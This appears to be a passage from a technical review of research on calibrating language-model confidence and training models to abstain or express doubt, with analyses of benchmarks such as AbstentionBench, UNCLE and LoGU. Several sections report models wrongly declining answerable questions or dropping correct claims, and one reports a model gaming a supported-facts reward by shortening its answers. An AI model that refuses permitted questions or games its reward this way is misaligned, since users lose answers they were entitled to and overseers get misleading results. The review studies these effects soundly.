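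Results also depend on how much of a subject is left out of training. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) used data from 20 benchmarks to train a model that reads a question and another model's answer and estimates the chance that the answer is correct. Leaving some benchmarks out of training lowered AUROC on them by only 0.002 on average, probably because similar benchmarks remained. The model did worse when a whole group of subjects was left out, with a lower AUROC and an ECE of 0.27. Even when specialist subjects were in the training data, the model gave an estimate above 0.8 to 17–22% of wrong answers on the chemistry set, the graduate-level science set and a set covering law and finance.

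### What to recalibrate on a local sample

In most of these experiments, the model still ranked answers better than chance in the new subject, so a small set of graded answers can correct the level of its confidence. Hayes and colleagues graded about 100 answers from each held-out group of subjects and used them to adjust the estimates without retraining. This reduced ECE from 0.27 to 0.05 but did not restore the lost AUROC.

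They used Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to the graded answers. In its usual form, it turns a stated confidence *c* into

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*)) + *b*))).

The number *b* shifts all confidences up or down, and *a* spreads them out or draws them together. In the TruthfulQA case, where average confidence was perhaps 0.60 and accuracy was 78%, setting *a* to 1 and *b* to 0.86 would turn 0.60 into 0.78, 0.30 into 0.50 and 0.90 into 0.96. As long as *a* is positive, the ranking of answers by confidence stays the same. Confidences of exactly 0 or 1 must first be moved slightly away from those values, because the logarithm is infinite there.

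Temperature scaling is the special case with *b* fixed at zero. It can lower a confidence of 0.9 towards 0.5 but never below, so it can't correct that confidence fully if the model is right only 30% of the time. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) compared the methods on eleven models and two tasks, and Platt scaling did best every time. With Gemma3-1B on science exam questions, ECE was 0.69 before adjustment, 0.26 after temperature scaling and 0.03 after Platt scaling.

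Isotonic regression, another common method, can fit any rising curve. Its ECE was about as low as Platt scaling's in that comparison, but it reduced the number of distinct confidence levels from an average of 20 to five, and in the worst cases to one. With only one level, no threshold can separate the answers to show from those to withhold. Platt scaling is therefore safer for abstention.

The graded answers used to fit a correction should come from the same model, and from questions as difficult as those it will face in use. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) fitted corrections to the probabilities of answer tokens on mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 82% of GSM8K right and 35% of a harder version. A correction fitted on GSM8K lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on the harder version, but one fitted on the harder version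 raised ECE on GSM8K by about 0.2. A correction fitted to a Qwen model's answers raised Llama's ECE on GSM8K by 0.46 or more. A developer should therefore repeat the fit after each model update and for each form of confidence report.

Ma and colleagues found that just 50 graded answers helped substantially, though easier datasets needed more because a random sample from them contains few errors. With 100 answers and an accuracy of 70%, average accuracy can be estimated to within about nine percentage points. That is precise enough to estimate an overall shift, but not to correct ten bins of ten answers separately, because the accuracy estimate for each bin could be off by nearly 30 points.

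The developer needs to set the abstention threshold again after the adjustment, preferably keeping some graded answers aside to check the error rate among answers above it. The same sample gives a rough AUROC, to within about 0.1 if it contains 100 answers. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, Platt scaling will give nearly every answer the same confidence, equal to the average accuracy. The developer then needs training questions from the new subject or a different signal of confidence. Until one of these is in place, someone should check all the answers if the average accuracy is unacceptable, and none otherwise.

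## Checking new kinds of question

Most of the medical, legal and science questions in the previous tests had an answer, so a model mainly needed to abstain when its own answer was likely to be wrong. Users also ask questions that a model should decline for other reasons, and training a model to decline for one reason may not help it decline for another, even within a single subject.

| Reason to abstain | Invented example | What the model has to check |
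|---|---|---|
| It never learned the fact | Who was mayor of a small Norwegian town in 1931? | Its own memory |
| Information is missing | A shop cuts its prices by 20%. What does the coat cost now? | Whether the question or document supplies everything the answer needs |
| A premise is false | Why did Australia move its capital to Perth? | The question's assumptions, against its memory |
| The event came after training | Who won last week's election? | When its knowledge ends, and how quickly the fact can change |
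| It is a matter of opinion | Is jazz better than opera? | Whether informed people could disagree |

A model can find that the coat's original price is missing by reading the question closely. Nothing is wrong with the question about the mayor, so the model has to judge whether it remembers the answer, and training on problems like the coat gives it no practice at that. Conversely, a model that has learned to decline when a topic is unfamiliar may well answer the coat question, since every word in it is familiar.

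The false premise requires both checks, because the model must detect the assumption and also recall that the capital is Canberra. With recent events, good recall can even cause errors. If an office has changed hands since the training data ended, a model that reliably recalls the earlier holder may give that name with high confidence.

AbstentionBench uses a similar list of reasons. Kirichenko and colleagues separate missing context from unclear intent and add questions that nobody can answer yet. The benchmark has no category for ordinary facts that a particular model never learned, since those differ between models. A high score is therefore mostly evidence that a model can check whether a question is answerable, and only weak evidence that it can judge its own memory.

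### Uneven skills before abstention training

In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on six groups of questions. The models handled only the group with unknown answers well. They declined nearly all the questions in one set widely known to be unanswered, but almost none of the medical cases with missing patient details. Model size hardly mattered, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall.

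More accurate models declined to answer more of the school mathematics problems made unanswerable by missing context, but fewer of the questions about facts that had changed since training. A single general ability to recognize unanswerable questions would not produce these opposite trends.

The stages of ordinary training also affected the groups differently. Kirichenko and colleagues tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an openly documented model built on Llama 3.1. SFT and preference training improved abstention on most groups, but SFT sharply reduced it on questions with missing context. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few such questions. The final stage, RLVR on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check, then reduced abstention.

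Two models given further training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They also abstained less in mathematics and science, the subjects of that training. When one of the models was allowed to reason at greater length, its accuracy rose but its abstention stayed the same or fell. Its reasoning often expressed doubt that its final answer omitted, so some of the failures occurred after the model had detected the problem.

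Newer generations have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The drop in abstention after reasoning training is avoidable, since GracefulRL, which rewards declining to answer, could raise it on this benchmark after training on mathematics alone.

### Training on questions about time

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on one kind of unanswerable question and tested them on others. Their training set, TimeQA, pairs long documents with questions about particular dates or periods. One question is who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. The right response is "No Answer", because she had divorced in 1965, but GPT-4o named a later husband.

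They then tested the models on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. For about half of the 3,000 questions they sampled, the passage didn't contain the answer. The table shows the results of training on the easier part of TimeQA.

| Model | Training | Unanswerable questions declined (of 1,531) | Answerable questions declined (of 1,469) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 193 (13%) | 19 (1%) |
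| 7B | SFT | 1,062 (69%) | 330 (22%) |
| 1.5B | None | 1,266 (83%) | 1,047 (71%) |
| 1.5B | SFT | 1,052 (69%) | 665 (45%) |
| 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 11 (0.7%) | 4 (0.3%) |

After SFT, the 7B model wrongly declined far more questions, but the increase in correct refusals was much larger. Its share of correct decisions to answer or decline rose from 55% to 73%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that abstention is hard to generalize to new domains, which is too pessimistic for this result.

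They also write that this training consistently improved correct refusals for both models. But in their own figures, the 1.5B model correctly declined 214 fewer SQuAD questions than before. Its wrong refusals fell by 382, so its share of correct decisions still rose from 56% to 62%. The untrained model had declined most questions of either type, and training made it less reluctant to answer and slightly better at choosing which questions to decline.

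Transfer was much weaker on MMLU and on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a text. Zhou and colleagues made 12% of the questions unanswerable by removing the correct option. The 7B model's correct refusals rose from 17 to 42 on MMLU and from 7 to 33 on HellaSwag, out of about 240 unanswerable questions on each. Its wrong refusals also rose, from 60 to 92 on MMLU and from 44 to 134 on HellaSwag.

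This contrast could arise because the tasks require different checks. TimeQA and SQuAD both require a model to look for an answer in a passage and notice when it isn't there. To notice that the right option is missing from an MMLU question, a model has to know enough to rule out every option given. The format also changed from free answers to multiple choice, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

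The results also don't show whether the models remained useful. After SFT, both models gave exactly the expected response to fewer than 4% of the TimeQA questions, and Zhou and colleagues don't report how accurately the models answered the SQuAD questions.

### The effect of the mix

The reinforcement learning began with a short stage of SFT on worked solutions from OpenAI's o1. The model then earned up to 2 points for a correct answer, 1 point for correctly declining, and nothing for a wrong answer or a needless refusal. An answer that shared some words with the correct one earned partial credit, which made guessing more attractive. (A separate half point rewarded the right format.)

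Zhou and colleagues tried two mixes of training questions. The original one contained 12.4% unanswerable questions, and a smaller, balanced one contained 50%.

| Unanswerable share in training | Unanswerable TimeQA questions declined | Answerable TimeQA questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| 12.4% | 123 of 322 (38%) | 228 of 2,544 (9%) |
| 50% | 322 of 322 (100%) | 2,544 of 2,544 (100%) |

The model trained on the original mix declined more than a third of the unanswerable questions in TimeQA but fewer than 1% of those in SQuAD. The researchers describe it as largely ignoring abstention, which fits SQuAD but is too strong for TimeQA. The model trained on the balanced mix declined everything.

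The reward helps to explain both outcomes. When 12.4% of the questions are unanswerable, a model that always declines earns an average of 0.124 points per question. A model that always answers earns more than that if it averages 0.15 points on the answerable questions. When 50% are unanswerable, it has to average more than 1 of the 2 possible points on the answerable questions to beat constant refusal, which is difficult for a small model early in training. A model that could tell the two kinds of question apart would do better than either, but training can settle on constant refusal before the model learns the difference, as Arora and colleagues also found. Zhou and colleagues did not test any share between 12.4% and 50%.

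### Rewarding a model for naming what is missing

*Abstain-R1* had more success with reinforcement learning. On unanswerable questions, its model earned 0.3 points for declining and another 0.7 if its explanation matched a reference explanation of what was wrong. On answerable questions, it earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost 1 for declining. The table shows how refusals changed in each domain of the paper's main test.

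| Domain | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Difference after training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 10% → 98% | 34% → 21% | 77 |
| Mathematics | 6.4% → 68.6% | 4.5% → 0.4% | 68 |
| Biology | 20% → 82% | 34% → 25% | 57 |
| Reading comprehension | 2.5% → 76% | 23.5% → 29% | 47 |
| Medicine | 0% → 53% | 5% → 11% | 42 |
| Fact-checking | 12% → 73% | 47% → 50% | 23 |
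| Ethics | 8% → 31% | 0% → 8% | 23 |
| World knowledge | 20.5% → 58.5% | 21.5% → 39% | 20 |

The trained model was most selective on social bias and mathematics, where the wording often reveals the problem. One bias question describes a wealthy family and a family on welfare, then asks which is more involved in its child's education, without giving evidence about either. The model was least selective on world knowledge, where its wrong refusals nearly doubled. This pattern fits the distinction between checking a question and checking memory, although the domains also differ in difficulty.

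These results don't test transfer, because the model's initial SFT used questions from the same twelve collections, including SQuAD. A version trained only on SUM, the set of edited mathematics problems, without the initial SFT, provides a better test. Across all domains, it declined 65.1% of unanswerable questions and 12.5% of answerable ones. The starting model, given the same prompt, declined 9.4% and 18.8%.

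Only about a third of the test is mathematics. Even if this version had made no mistakes there, it must have declined at least 48% of the unanswerable questions in the other domains and at most 19% of the answerable ones, compared with about 11% and 26% for the starting model. Training on faulty mathematics problems therefore improved decisions about other faulty questions. However, this version correctly explained the fault in only 8.5% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 55.1% for the full model, so its refusals would have been less useful to a user.

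*Abstain-R1* also claims that its abstention policy transfers beyond its training domains, citing multiple-choice questions about Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India. On these questions, the full model's refusal rate rose from 39.7% to 45.5% when the question was unanswerable and from 35.4% to 38.9% when it was answerable, so the model became only slightly more selective. The claim has better support from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, where correct refusals rose from 35.8% to 60.6% and wrong ones from 8.6% to 12.0%. On MMLU, correct refusals hardly changed (15.0% to 14.6%).

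### Why the two experiments differed

Zhou and colleagues' reinforcement learning almost eliminated refusals on new questions, while Abstain-R1's increased them. The rewards probably don't explain this difference, because Abstain-R1's gave the model less reason to decline a doubtful question. Suppose a question has a 50% chance of being unanswerable, and the model would answer it correctly half the time if it is answerable. Without partial credit, declining and answering would each earn 0.5 points on average in Zhou and colleagues' scheme. In Abstain-R1's, declining would earn 0, even with a correct explanation, and answering would earn 0.25.

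The mix of questions is a more likely cause. About 30% of Abstain-R1's reinforcement learning data was unanswerable, and SUM contains an intact version of each edited problem, so a model can't succeed by associating refusal with certain topics. Model size may also have mattered. Abstain-R1 has 3 billion parameters. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of SUM problems than bigger models did to learn to refuse.

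The models also started with different refusal rates. Before training, Zhou and colleagues' 1.5B model already declined 83% of SQuAD's unanswerable questions, so its rate had much more room to fall than to rise. Abstain-R1's starting model declined only 9.4% on the main test, perhaps partly because the test counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" in a set format. Adding five worked examples to the prompt, one of them unanswerable, raised this to 59.2% without any training, with wrong refusals at 23.2%. Part of Abstain-R1's improvement may therefore come from learning when and how to use the phrase.

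In both experiments, the prompt included an instruction for responding to an unanswerable question, so the presence of such an instruction can't explain the difference, though its wording might. To identify the cause, someone would have to train the same model on both datasets with the same share of unanswerable questions.

### Concepts that don't exist

No one can answer questions about invented things, but their wording can look normal, so a model has to detect that it has no information about the thing. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created more than 60,000 such concepts, including the term "entermolecule chemistry" and the event "Battle for Wagner", by recombining parts of real names. They discarded any name that appeared in a text collection of 2.3 trillion tokens.

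Models were asked either whether a concept exists or a question that assumes it does, such as when it originated. The table shows how often the models failed to abstain when asked about invented terms. The GPT-OSS figures cover only responses that reached a final answer.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where was it discovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
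| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 2% | 41% | 31% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |

GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, nearly always recognized that a term was doubtful when asked directly, but often explained the same kind of term when the question assumed it was real. A developer who trains a model on questions such as "Does X exist?" should therefore also test it on questions that assume X exists, where the model has to make that check unprompted. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed even the direct question 29% of the time for invented events, places and works.

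Jung and Gonen compared abstention on invented concepts with abstention on real ones, across eight models and several kinds of prompt. The correlation was 0.76 for rare real concepts, which appeared at most 15 times in the text collection, and 0.32 for common ones. They did not train any models, but the result suggests that training a model to decline questions about invented concepts might also make it decline questions about rare real ones.

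That would help when the model doesn't know the rare concept but make it abstain unnecessarily when it does. Jung and Gonen did not check which rare concepts each model knew, so their correlation can't distinguish the two cases. Models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common ones, which suggests that some were more cautious in general. A test of this kind of training should include rare facts that the untrained model gets right.

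Training on invented names also can't replace training on false premises. An and colleagues' GeoDe model declined far more questions about invented entities than questions with false premises about familiar things.

### When the score transfers but the threshold does not

A model can fail on a new kind of question because it no longer distinguishes answerable questions from unanswerable ones, or because it still distinguishes them but its threshold for declining is too high or too low. Luo, He and colleagues (2026) separated these two failures in *You Only Pass Once*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a passage and a question, and tested several ways of judging whether the passage contained the answer.

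Their simplest method leaves the model unchanged. It averages the model's activations **h** over answerable examples and over unanswerable ones, and takes the difference:

**d** = mean(**h** | answerable) − mean(**h** | unanswerable).

The score for a new question is **d** · **h**, and the system declines if the score is below a threshold. The table compares this fixed direction with two kinds of training on the same judgment. It gives the share of correct judgments on four sets of questions about passages, where half of the questions are unanswerable.

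| Method | Same dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed direction | 82.5% | 80.2% |
| Small network trained to edit activations | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| Trained adapter weights (LoRA) | 91.2% | 68.9% |
| Asking the untrained model | 71.3% | 71.3% |

On new datasets, both trained methods did worse than simply asking the untrained model. The comparison favors the fixed direction, however, because Luo, He and colleagues reset its threshold to the median score on each new dataset, while the trained methods kept the decision rule they had learned. Resetting the threshold required no labels, but it relied on knowing that exactly half of the questions were unanswerable. All four datasets also involve the same reason for abstaining, a passage that lacks the answer.

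Luo, He and colleagues report a fairer test of the trained approach in an appendix. They trained an activation-editing network on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts from a text, to choose between two answers or respond "cannot answer". They then tested the network on HellaSwag and on αNLI, a test of choosing the better explanation for two observations. They made a quarter of these test items unanswerable by replacing the relevant text with unrelated text.

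| Method | HellaSwag | αNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network, original decision rule | 68.2% | 73.3% |
| Trained network, new threshold | 74.4% | 81.0% |
| Untrained model with a prompt, new threshold | 78.4% | 81.5% |

The figures count both correct answers and correct refusals. A new threshold recovered six to eight percentage points without retraining. The network's "cannot answer" probability had an AUROC of at least 0.92 throughout these experiments, so it still distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions well. The original decision rule was too cautious and made the network decline about 27% of the answerable HellaSwag questions.

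Adding αNLI to the training data, while keeping the total number of examples the same, reduced these wrong refusals on HellaSwag to 10%. Accuracy rose to 74.4% without a new threshold, so training on two sources helped as much as adjusting the threshold afterwards. Neither remedy beat the untrained model with a suitable prompt and its own new threshold. Developers testing transfer should include that alternative, since it needs no extra training.

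The score itself transferred less well in a smaller model. Luo, He and colleagues computed the fixed direction on each of five datasets and applied it to the other four. The AUROC averaged 0.88 for the 7B model but 0.74 for the 1.5B model, for which two of the twenty dataset pairs scored below chance. The αNLI and HellaSwag items are also fairly artificial, because replacing the text leaves traces that a model can detect without determining whether the question has an answer.

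Once a system is in use, its developer won't know what share of questions is unanswerable, so an abstention threshold based on that share could be badly wrong. A small labeled sample of questions for each reason to abstain, along with similar answerable questions, would show whether one threshold works for all of those reasons. If it doesn't, the system needs to recognize the kind of question before deciding whether to answer.

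## Checking long answers

A short question requires one decision about whether to answer or decline, but a biography requires dozens, because the model has learned some of the facts and not others. In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, write biographies of people from Wikipedia. The average biography contained 17.7 correct claims and 27.9 incorrect ones. Declining the request would have withheld about 18 correct claims. A well-calibrated confidence of 39% for the whole text wouldn't have shown the reader which claims to believe, so the model has to express uncertainty about individual claims.

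In a long answer, the model also chooses which facts to include. If the prompt doesn't ask for a birth date, the model can give one, write "I don't know the birth date", or omit it. Training on short questions doesn't train this choice, because each question asks for a specific fact and a refusal is the whole reply.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Most tests of long answers follow similar steps.

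1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, each with one piece of information. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" becomes three claims.
2. A search finds passages about each claim, in Wikipedia or on the web.
3. A language model judges whether the passages support the claim.
4. Claims that express doubt go into a separate group. To check whether a doubt was justified, *LoGU* turns it into a short question, such as "When was she born?", and counts the doubt as justified if the model answers wrongly.

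Two ratios summarize the result:

Factual accuracy = correct claims / (correct claims + incorrect claims)

Uncertain accuracy = justified doubts / all doubts

Language models are fairly reliable judges when given the evidence. *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's ratings of 312 sentences with those of two people. The correlation was 0.88, close to the 0.91 between the two people's ratings.

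A bigger problem is that factual accuracy doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. A biography that gives only a name and a profession can score 100%. A model trained with reinforcement learning can quickly learn to exploit this. Early runs for *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) rewarded a model only for supported facts, and its responses became much shorter within a few training steps. A tester therefore also needs to count the correct claims, or decide in advance which facts an answer should contain.

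### Asking for the same facts in both formats

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *UNCLE*. They built a benchmark of about 4,000 requests for long answers and more than 20,000 short questions about people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. Each request for a long answer lists the facts to include. For example, one request is for a paragraph about the film *V for Vendetta* that gives its length, language, production designer, producer, distribution format and awards. Six short questions cover the same facts one at a time. The reference answers come from Wikidata, a public database.

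To find out what a model knows, the researchers ask each short question five times. They count the fact as known if at least one answer is correct and as unknown otherwise. They then ask the model for both short and long answers and instruct it to express uncertainty about anything it is unsure of. GPT-4o labels each fact in these answers as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Human annotators agreed with 95% of its labels for long answers and 93% for short ones.

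Besides factual and uncertain accuracy, the benchmark has three measures:

Unknown-to-uncertain rate = unknown facts the model doubts / all unknown facts

Known-to-correct rate = known facts the model states correctly / all known facts

Expression accuracy = (known facts stated correctly + unknown facts doubted) / all facts

Omitting a fact doesn't help, because GPT-4o's instructions tell it to label a missing fact as incorrect.

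Yang and colleagues first tested ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without further training. None expressed doubt about more than 6% of its unknown facts in either format, even though they were prompted to.

### What short-answer training carried over

They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct in three ways, each using SFT followed by preference training. The short-answer version used the method of Cheng and colleagues on TriviaQA. The long-answer version used *LoGU*'s method, and the mixed version used 70% long-answer and 30% short-answer examples. All three versions used the same number of examples, and none of the examples came from the benchmark.

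| Model and training | Long: unknown facts doubted | Long: known facts correct | Long: expression accuracy | Short: unknown facts doubted | Short: known facts correct | Short: expression accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 1.1% | 81.6% | 50.7% | 2.4% | 89.2% | 55.8% |
| Llama, short | 13.4% | 73.7% | 50.5% | 38.6% | 79.5% | 63.7% |
| Llama, long | 40.7% | 57.6% | 51.1% | 71.3% | 61.0% | 65.0% |
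| Llama, mixed | 34.2% | 65.7% | 53.6% | 38.1% | 79.4% | 63.5% |
| Mistral, none | 2.2% | 78.9% | 46.9% | 3.5% | 89.7% | 53.8% |
| Mistral, short | 10.8% | 79.5% | 47.0% | 45.8% | 77.0% | 64.1% |
| Mistral, long | 37.8% | 62.2% | 52.0% | 58.1% | 62.7% | 60.8% |
| Mistral, mixed | 43.1% | 61.2% | 53.7% | 28.1% | 81.9% | 59.5% |

Short-answer training made Llama express doubt about unknown facts more often, by 36 percentage points in short answers but only 12 in long ones. It also lowered Llama's score on known facts in long answers by eight points. Judging by the published scores, about 62% of the facts were known, so the loss on known facts in long answers cancelled out the gain on unknown ones.

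When the Llama model trained on short answers had to write a paragraph, it expressed less doubt and lost most of its ability to direct that doubt at facts it didn't know. The same scores imply that in long answers it expressed doubt about roughly 9% of known facts and 13% of unknown ones. In short answers, it did so for 14% of known facts and 39% of unknown ones.

### Does long training help short answers, "but not vice versa"?

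Yang and colleagues conclude that training on long answers improves short ones, but not vice versa. Llama's results support the first claim. Training on long answers raised its expression accuracy on short questions from 55.8% to 65.0%, slightly more than training on short questions did. But it also made the model much more cautious, and the share of known facts it stated correctly fell from 89.2% to 61.0%. A developer who mainly wants to avoid errors might accept this, but one who wants questions answered would choose the model trained on short answers. Mistral also improved on short questions after long-answer training, but less than after short-answer training.

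Long-answer training helped surprisingly little on long answers, raising Llama's expression accuracy by less than half a point. This overall score hides the fact that the model got better at placing its doubts. After long-answer training, it doubted 41% of unknown facts and only about 17% of known ones. But the share of known facts it stated correctly fell by 24 points, of which about 16 came from new doubts and the other eight from facts it now got wrong or left out. Factual accuracy, which covers only the facts stated without doubt, fell from 58.0% to 51.5%. By this count, which treats omissions as errors, a reader who took the absence of a doubt as a sign of reliability would have been worse off than before.

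The second half of the conclusion is less certain for Mistral because one row of the table is inconsistent. In the other rows, known facts make up about 58% of the total. With 79.5% of known facts correct and 10.8% of unknown facts doubted, expression accuracy after short-answer training should be about 51%, but the table gives 47.0%. Either that figure or one of the other two is wrong. If 51% is right, short-answer training helped Mistral's long answers almost as much as long-answer training did.

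The training sets also differed in more than answer length. The short questions were trivia, while the long ones asked about people and other named things, much like the test. Each long example contains many claims, so the long-trained model had many more judgments to learn from in the same number of examples. Short-answer training also taught the model to refuse unless all ten sampled answers were correct, while the test counts a fact as known if one answer in five is correct. A fact that the model gets right half the time would therefore usually be labeled a refusal in training but count as known in the test.

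A cleaner experiment would be to turn the claims in the long training answers into short questions and train a second model on those. Both models would then learn from the same facts and labels, and only the format would differ.

Other evidence suggests that models express less doubt in long answers even without such differences. Yang and colleagues put ten worked examples of doubt in the prompt instead of training the model. Llama then expressed doubt about 86.2% of unknown facts in short answers but only 12.5% in long ones. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) makes a closer comparison, using the same questions about images but requesting several sentences instead of a short final answer. Accuracy hardly changed (55.4% for short answers and 54.6% for long ones), but the models abstained less.

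### A figure that doesn't match the table

*UNCLE* also has a figure comparing how a model treats the same facts in short and long answers. According to the accompanying text, the Llama model trained on short answers expressed doubt about 43.5% of all facts in its long answers, and it also expressed doubt about most of these in its short answers. This would be strong transfer, but it contradicts the table.

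Llama stated 73.7% of known facts correctly in long answers, so it can have doubted at most 26.3% of them. It doubted 13.4% of unknown facts. Weighted by the shares of known and unknown facts, these rates mean that it doubted at most 21% of all facts, and the published uncertain accuracy puts the actual share at about 11%. Mistral shows the opposite discrepancy, with doubt about 0.6% of facts in long answers in the figure, lower than the roughly 9% implied by the table.

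The label "U-C" is also used inconsistently. In the caption it means doubt in the short answer and certainty in the long one, but in the text it means the reverse. The figure might cover a different set of facts, though the paper doesn't mention one. Yang and colleagues use the figure to argue that doubt carries over from short to long answers in Llama but not in Mistral. The table doesn't support this contrast, because it shows that the two models expressed doubt about similar shares of unknown facts (13.4% and 10.8%).

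### Varying the mix

The researchers also varied the share of long examples from 10% to 90% while keeping the total number of examples fixed. Performance on short questions worsened steadily as the share of long examples grew, and Mistral's expression accuracy on them fell by 7.8 points across the range. On long answers, Mistral's factual accuracy and expression accuracy both improved at first and then declined.

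Yang and colleagues used these results to choose a training mix with 70% long examples. They describe the mixed model as falling between the short-trained and long-trained models, but on long answers it had the highest expression accuracy for both Llama and Mistral. On short questions, the mixed Llama nearly matched the short-trained one, but the mixed Mistral scored below both other versions, so mixing is not always a safe compromise. Because the researchers chose the mix using this benchmark, its advantage may be smaller on other questions.

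### Other tests across answer lengths

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* that caution learned on short questions carried over to long answers. They trained Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B on trivia, mathematics problems (a quarter of them unanswerable) and requests for long answers. For short questions, a correct answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer nothing. After training, Qwen3-4B declined about 30% of requests for biographies and MiMo-7B about 20%.

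The training on long answers could have produced these refusals by itself. Its main reward was 1 point if every claim in the response was supported and 0 otherwise, so a refusal with no claims earned the point. The test also counted refusals as successes. The share of Qwen3-4B's biographies with no unsupported claim rose from 5% to 44%, but refusals could account for 30 of those 44 points. The average number of claims per biography also fell from 16.6 to 8.0. Since the models learned to decline whole biographies, this result is weak evidence about whether they could doubt single facts within one.

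There is also evidence that training in numerical confidence transfers from long answers to short ones. Zhang and colleagues' *LoVeC* trained models to rate their confidence in each sentence of a long answer, then tested them on TriviaQA. The models did about as well as methods that measure agreement among sampled answers. They also came close to a model trained with Bani-Harouni and colleagues' reward, although they were trained on less data, none of it trivia. This fits the Llama result in *UNCLE*. A model that has learned to rate each claim in a long answer can treat a short answer as a text with a single claim.

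### Training a model to write its doubts

*LoGU*'s method, which *UNCLE* used for its long-answer training, creates the examples from the model's own answers.

1. The model writes an answer, and GPT-4o splits and checks it with the help of retrieved passages.
2. GPT-4o rewrites false claims as specific doubts. A wrong birth date becomes "I am not sure when she was born."
3. The developer limits the share of doubts to a chosen value α. The number of doubts is at most α / (1 − α) times the number of correct claims, so with α at 20% and eight correct claims, the answer has at most two. The remaining false claims disappear.
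4. GPT-4o combines the correct claims and the doubts into a fluent text.

SFT on these texts teaches the model to express doubt. Preference training then teaches it where to do so, by ranking the rewritten answer above the original, and the original above a deliberately bad version that doubts correct claims and keeps the false ones.

Training raised Mistral's factual accuracy on biographies from 38.8% to 65.4%. False claims fell from 27.9 to 6.5 per answer, and the model expressed 6.3 doubts per answer. Correct claims also fell, from 17.7 to 12.3, although Yang and colleagues write that the training preserves the total information. On LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, correct claims fell from 28.4 to 21.8. Many doubts were unnecessary. When the trained Llama got short questions about the LongFact facts it had doubted, it could answer about half of them.

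Only ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions that need long answers, tests transfer, because the other three sets (biographies, LongFact and entities from users' chats) also supplied training questions. On ASQA, training raised Llama's factual accuracy from 77.9% to 87.3% and reduced its false claims from 3.9 to 2.0 per answer. These figures imply about 14 correct claims per answer before and after training. Only prompting the untrained model to express uncertainty led to slightly fewer false claims (1.7), but reduced the correct ones to about 7. The training therefore transferred well to a new kind of long answer, without the loss of correct claims seen on biographies.

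*LoGU* also tested whether the labels must come from the model being trained. When Llama's preference training used examples made from Mistral's answers instead of its own, factual accuracy was about two to three points lower. This small loss suggests that many of the facts one model gets wrong are also hard for the other, as Moran and Whiting's results would predict.

Long answers can express too much doubt to be useful. Human raters found *LoGU*'s answers most helpful with α at 20%, and both helpfulness and fluency declined at 60%.

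### Leaving out what the model can't support

In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) remove unreliable content instead of marking it. The base model answers each training question, guided by four examples. A larger model, Llama-3-405B, then checks the fragments of the answer against a reference.

The next step depends on how the fragments relate. In a biography, a wrong birthplace doesn't affect a correct profession, so the method deletes only the false statements. In a mathematical solution, each step depends on earlier ones, so if the third of five steps is wrong, the training target keeps the first two and ends with "Unsure from here". The developer can make the model more cautious by sampling five answers and building the target from a less accurate one.

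When a single Llama-3-70B model was trained this way for biographies, mathematics, medicine and programming, 87% of its statements were correct, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. But it supplied only 25% of the content that full answers would need, about half as much as the ordinarily fine-tuned model. Franzmeyer and colleagues also compared their method with cutting fragments from the end of each answer until the average length matched. Their method generally balanced correctness and completeness better, so its benefit doesn't come only from shorter answers.

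The main experiments in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* used the same four domains for training and testing. They show that one model can learn partial abstention in several subjects at once, but they don't test whether this transfers to a new one. If a model omits too much in a new subject, readers see only a shorter answer, so they are less likely to notice the problem than if the model expressed too many doubts.

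### Using ordinary long answers

The methods so far check the model's own answers against evidence. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, instead start from detailed answers that people wrote, and look for claims that are unfamiliar to the model. For each word of a claim, they compare the probability the model gives to words with the same meaning against the probability it gives to words that would either agree or contradict:

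score(word) = P(same meaning) / P(same meaning or contradiction)

uncertainty(claim) = 1 − the product of the scores of its words

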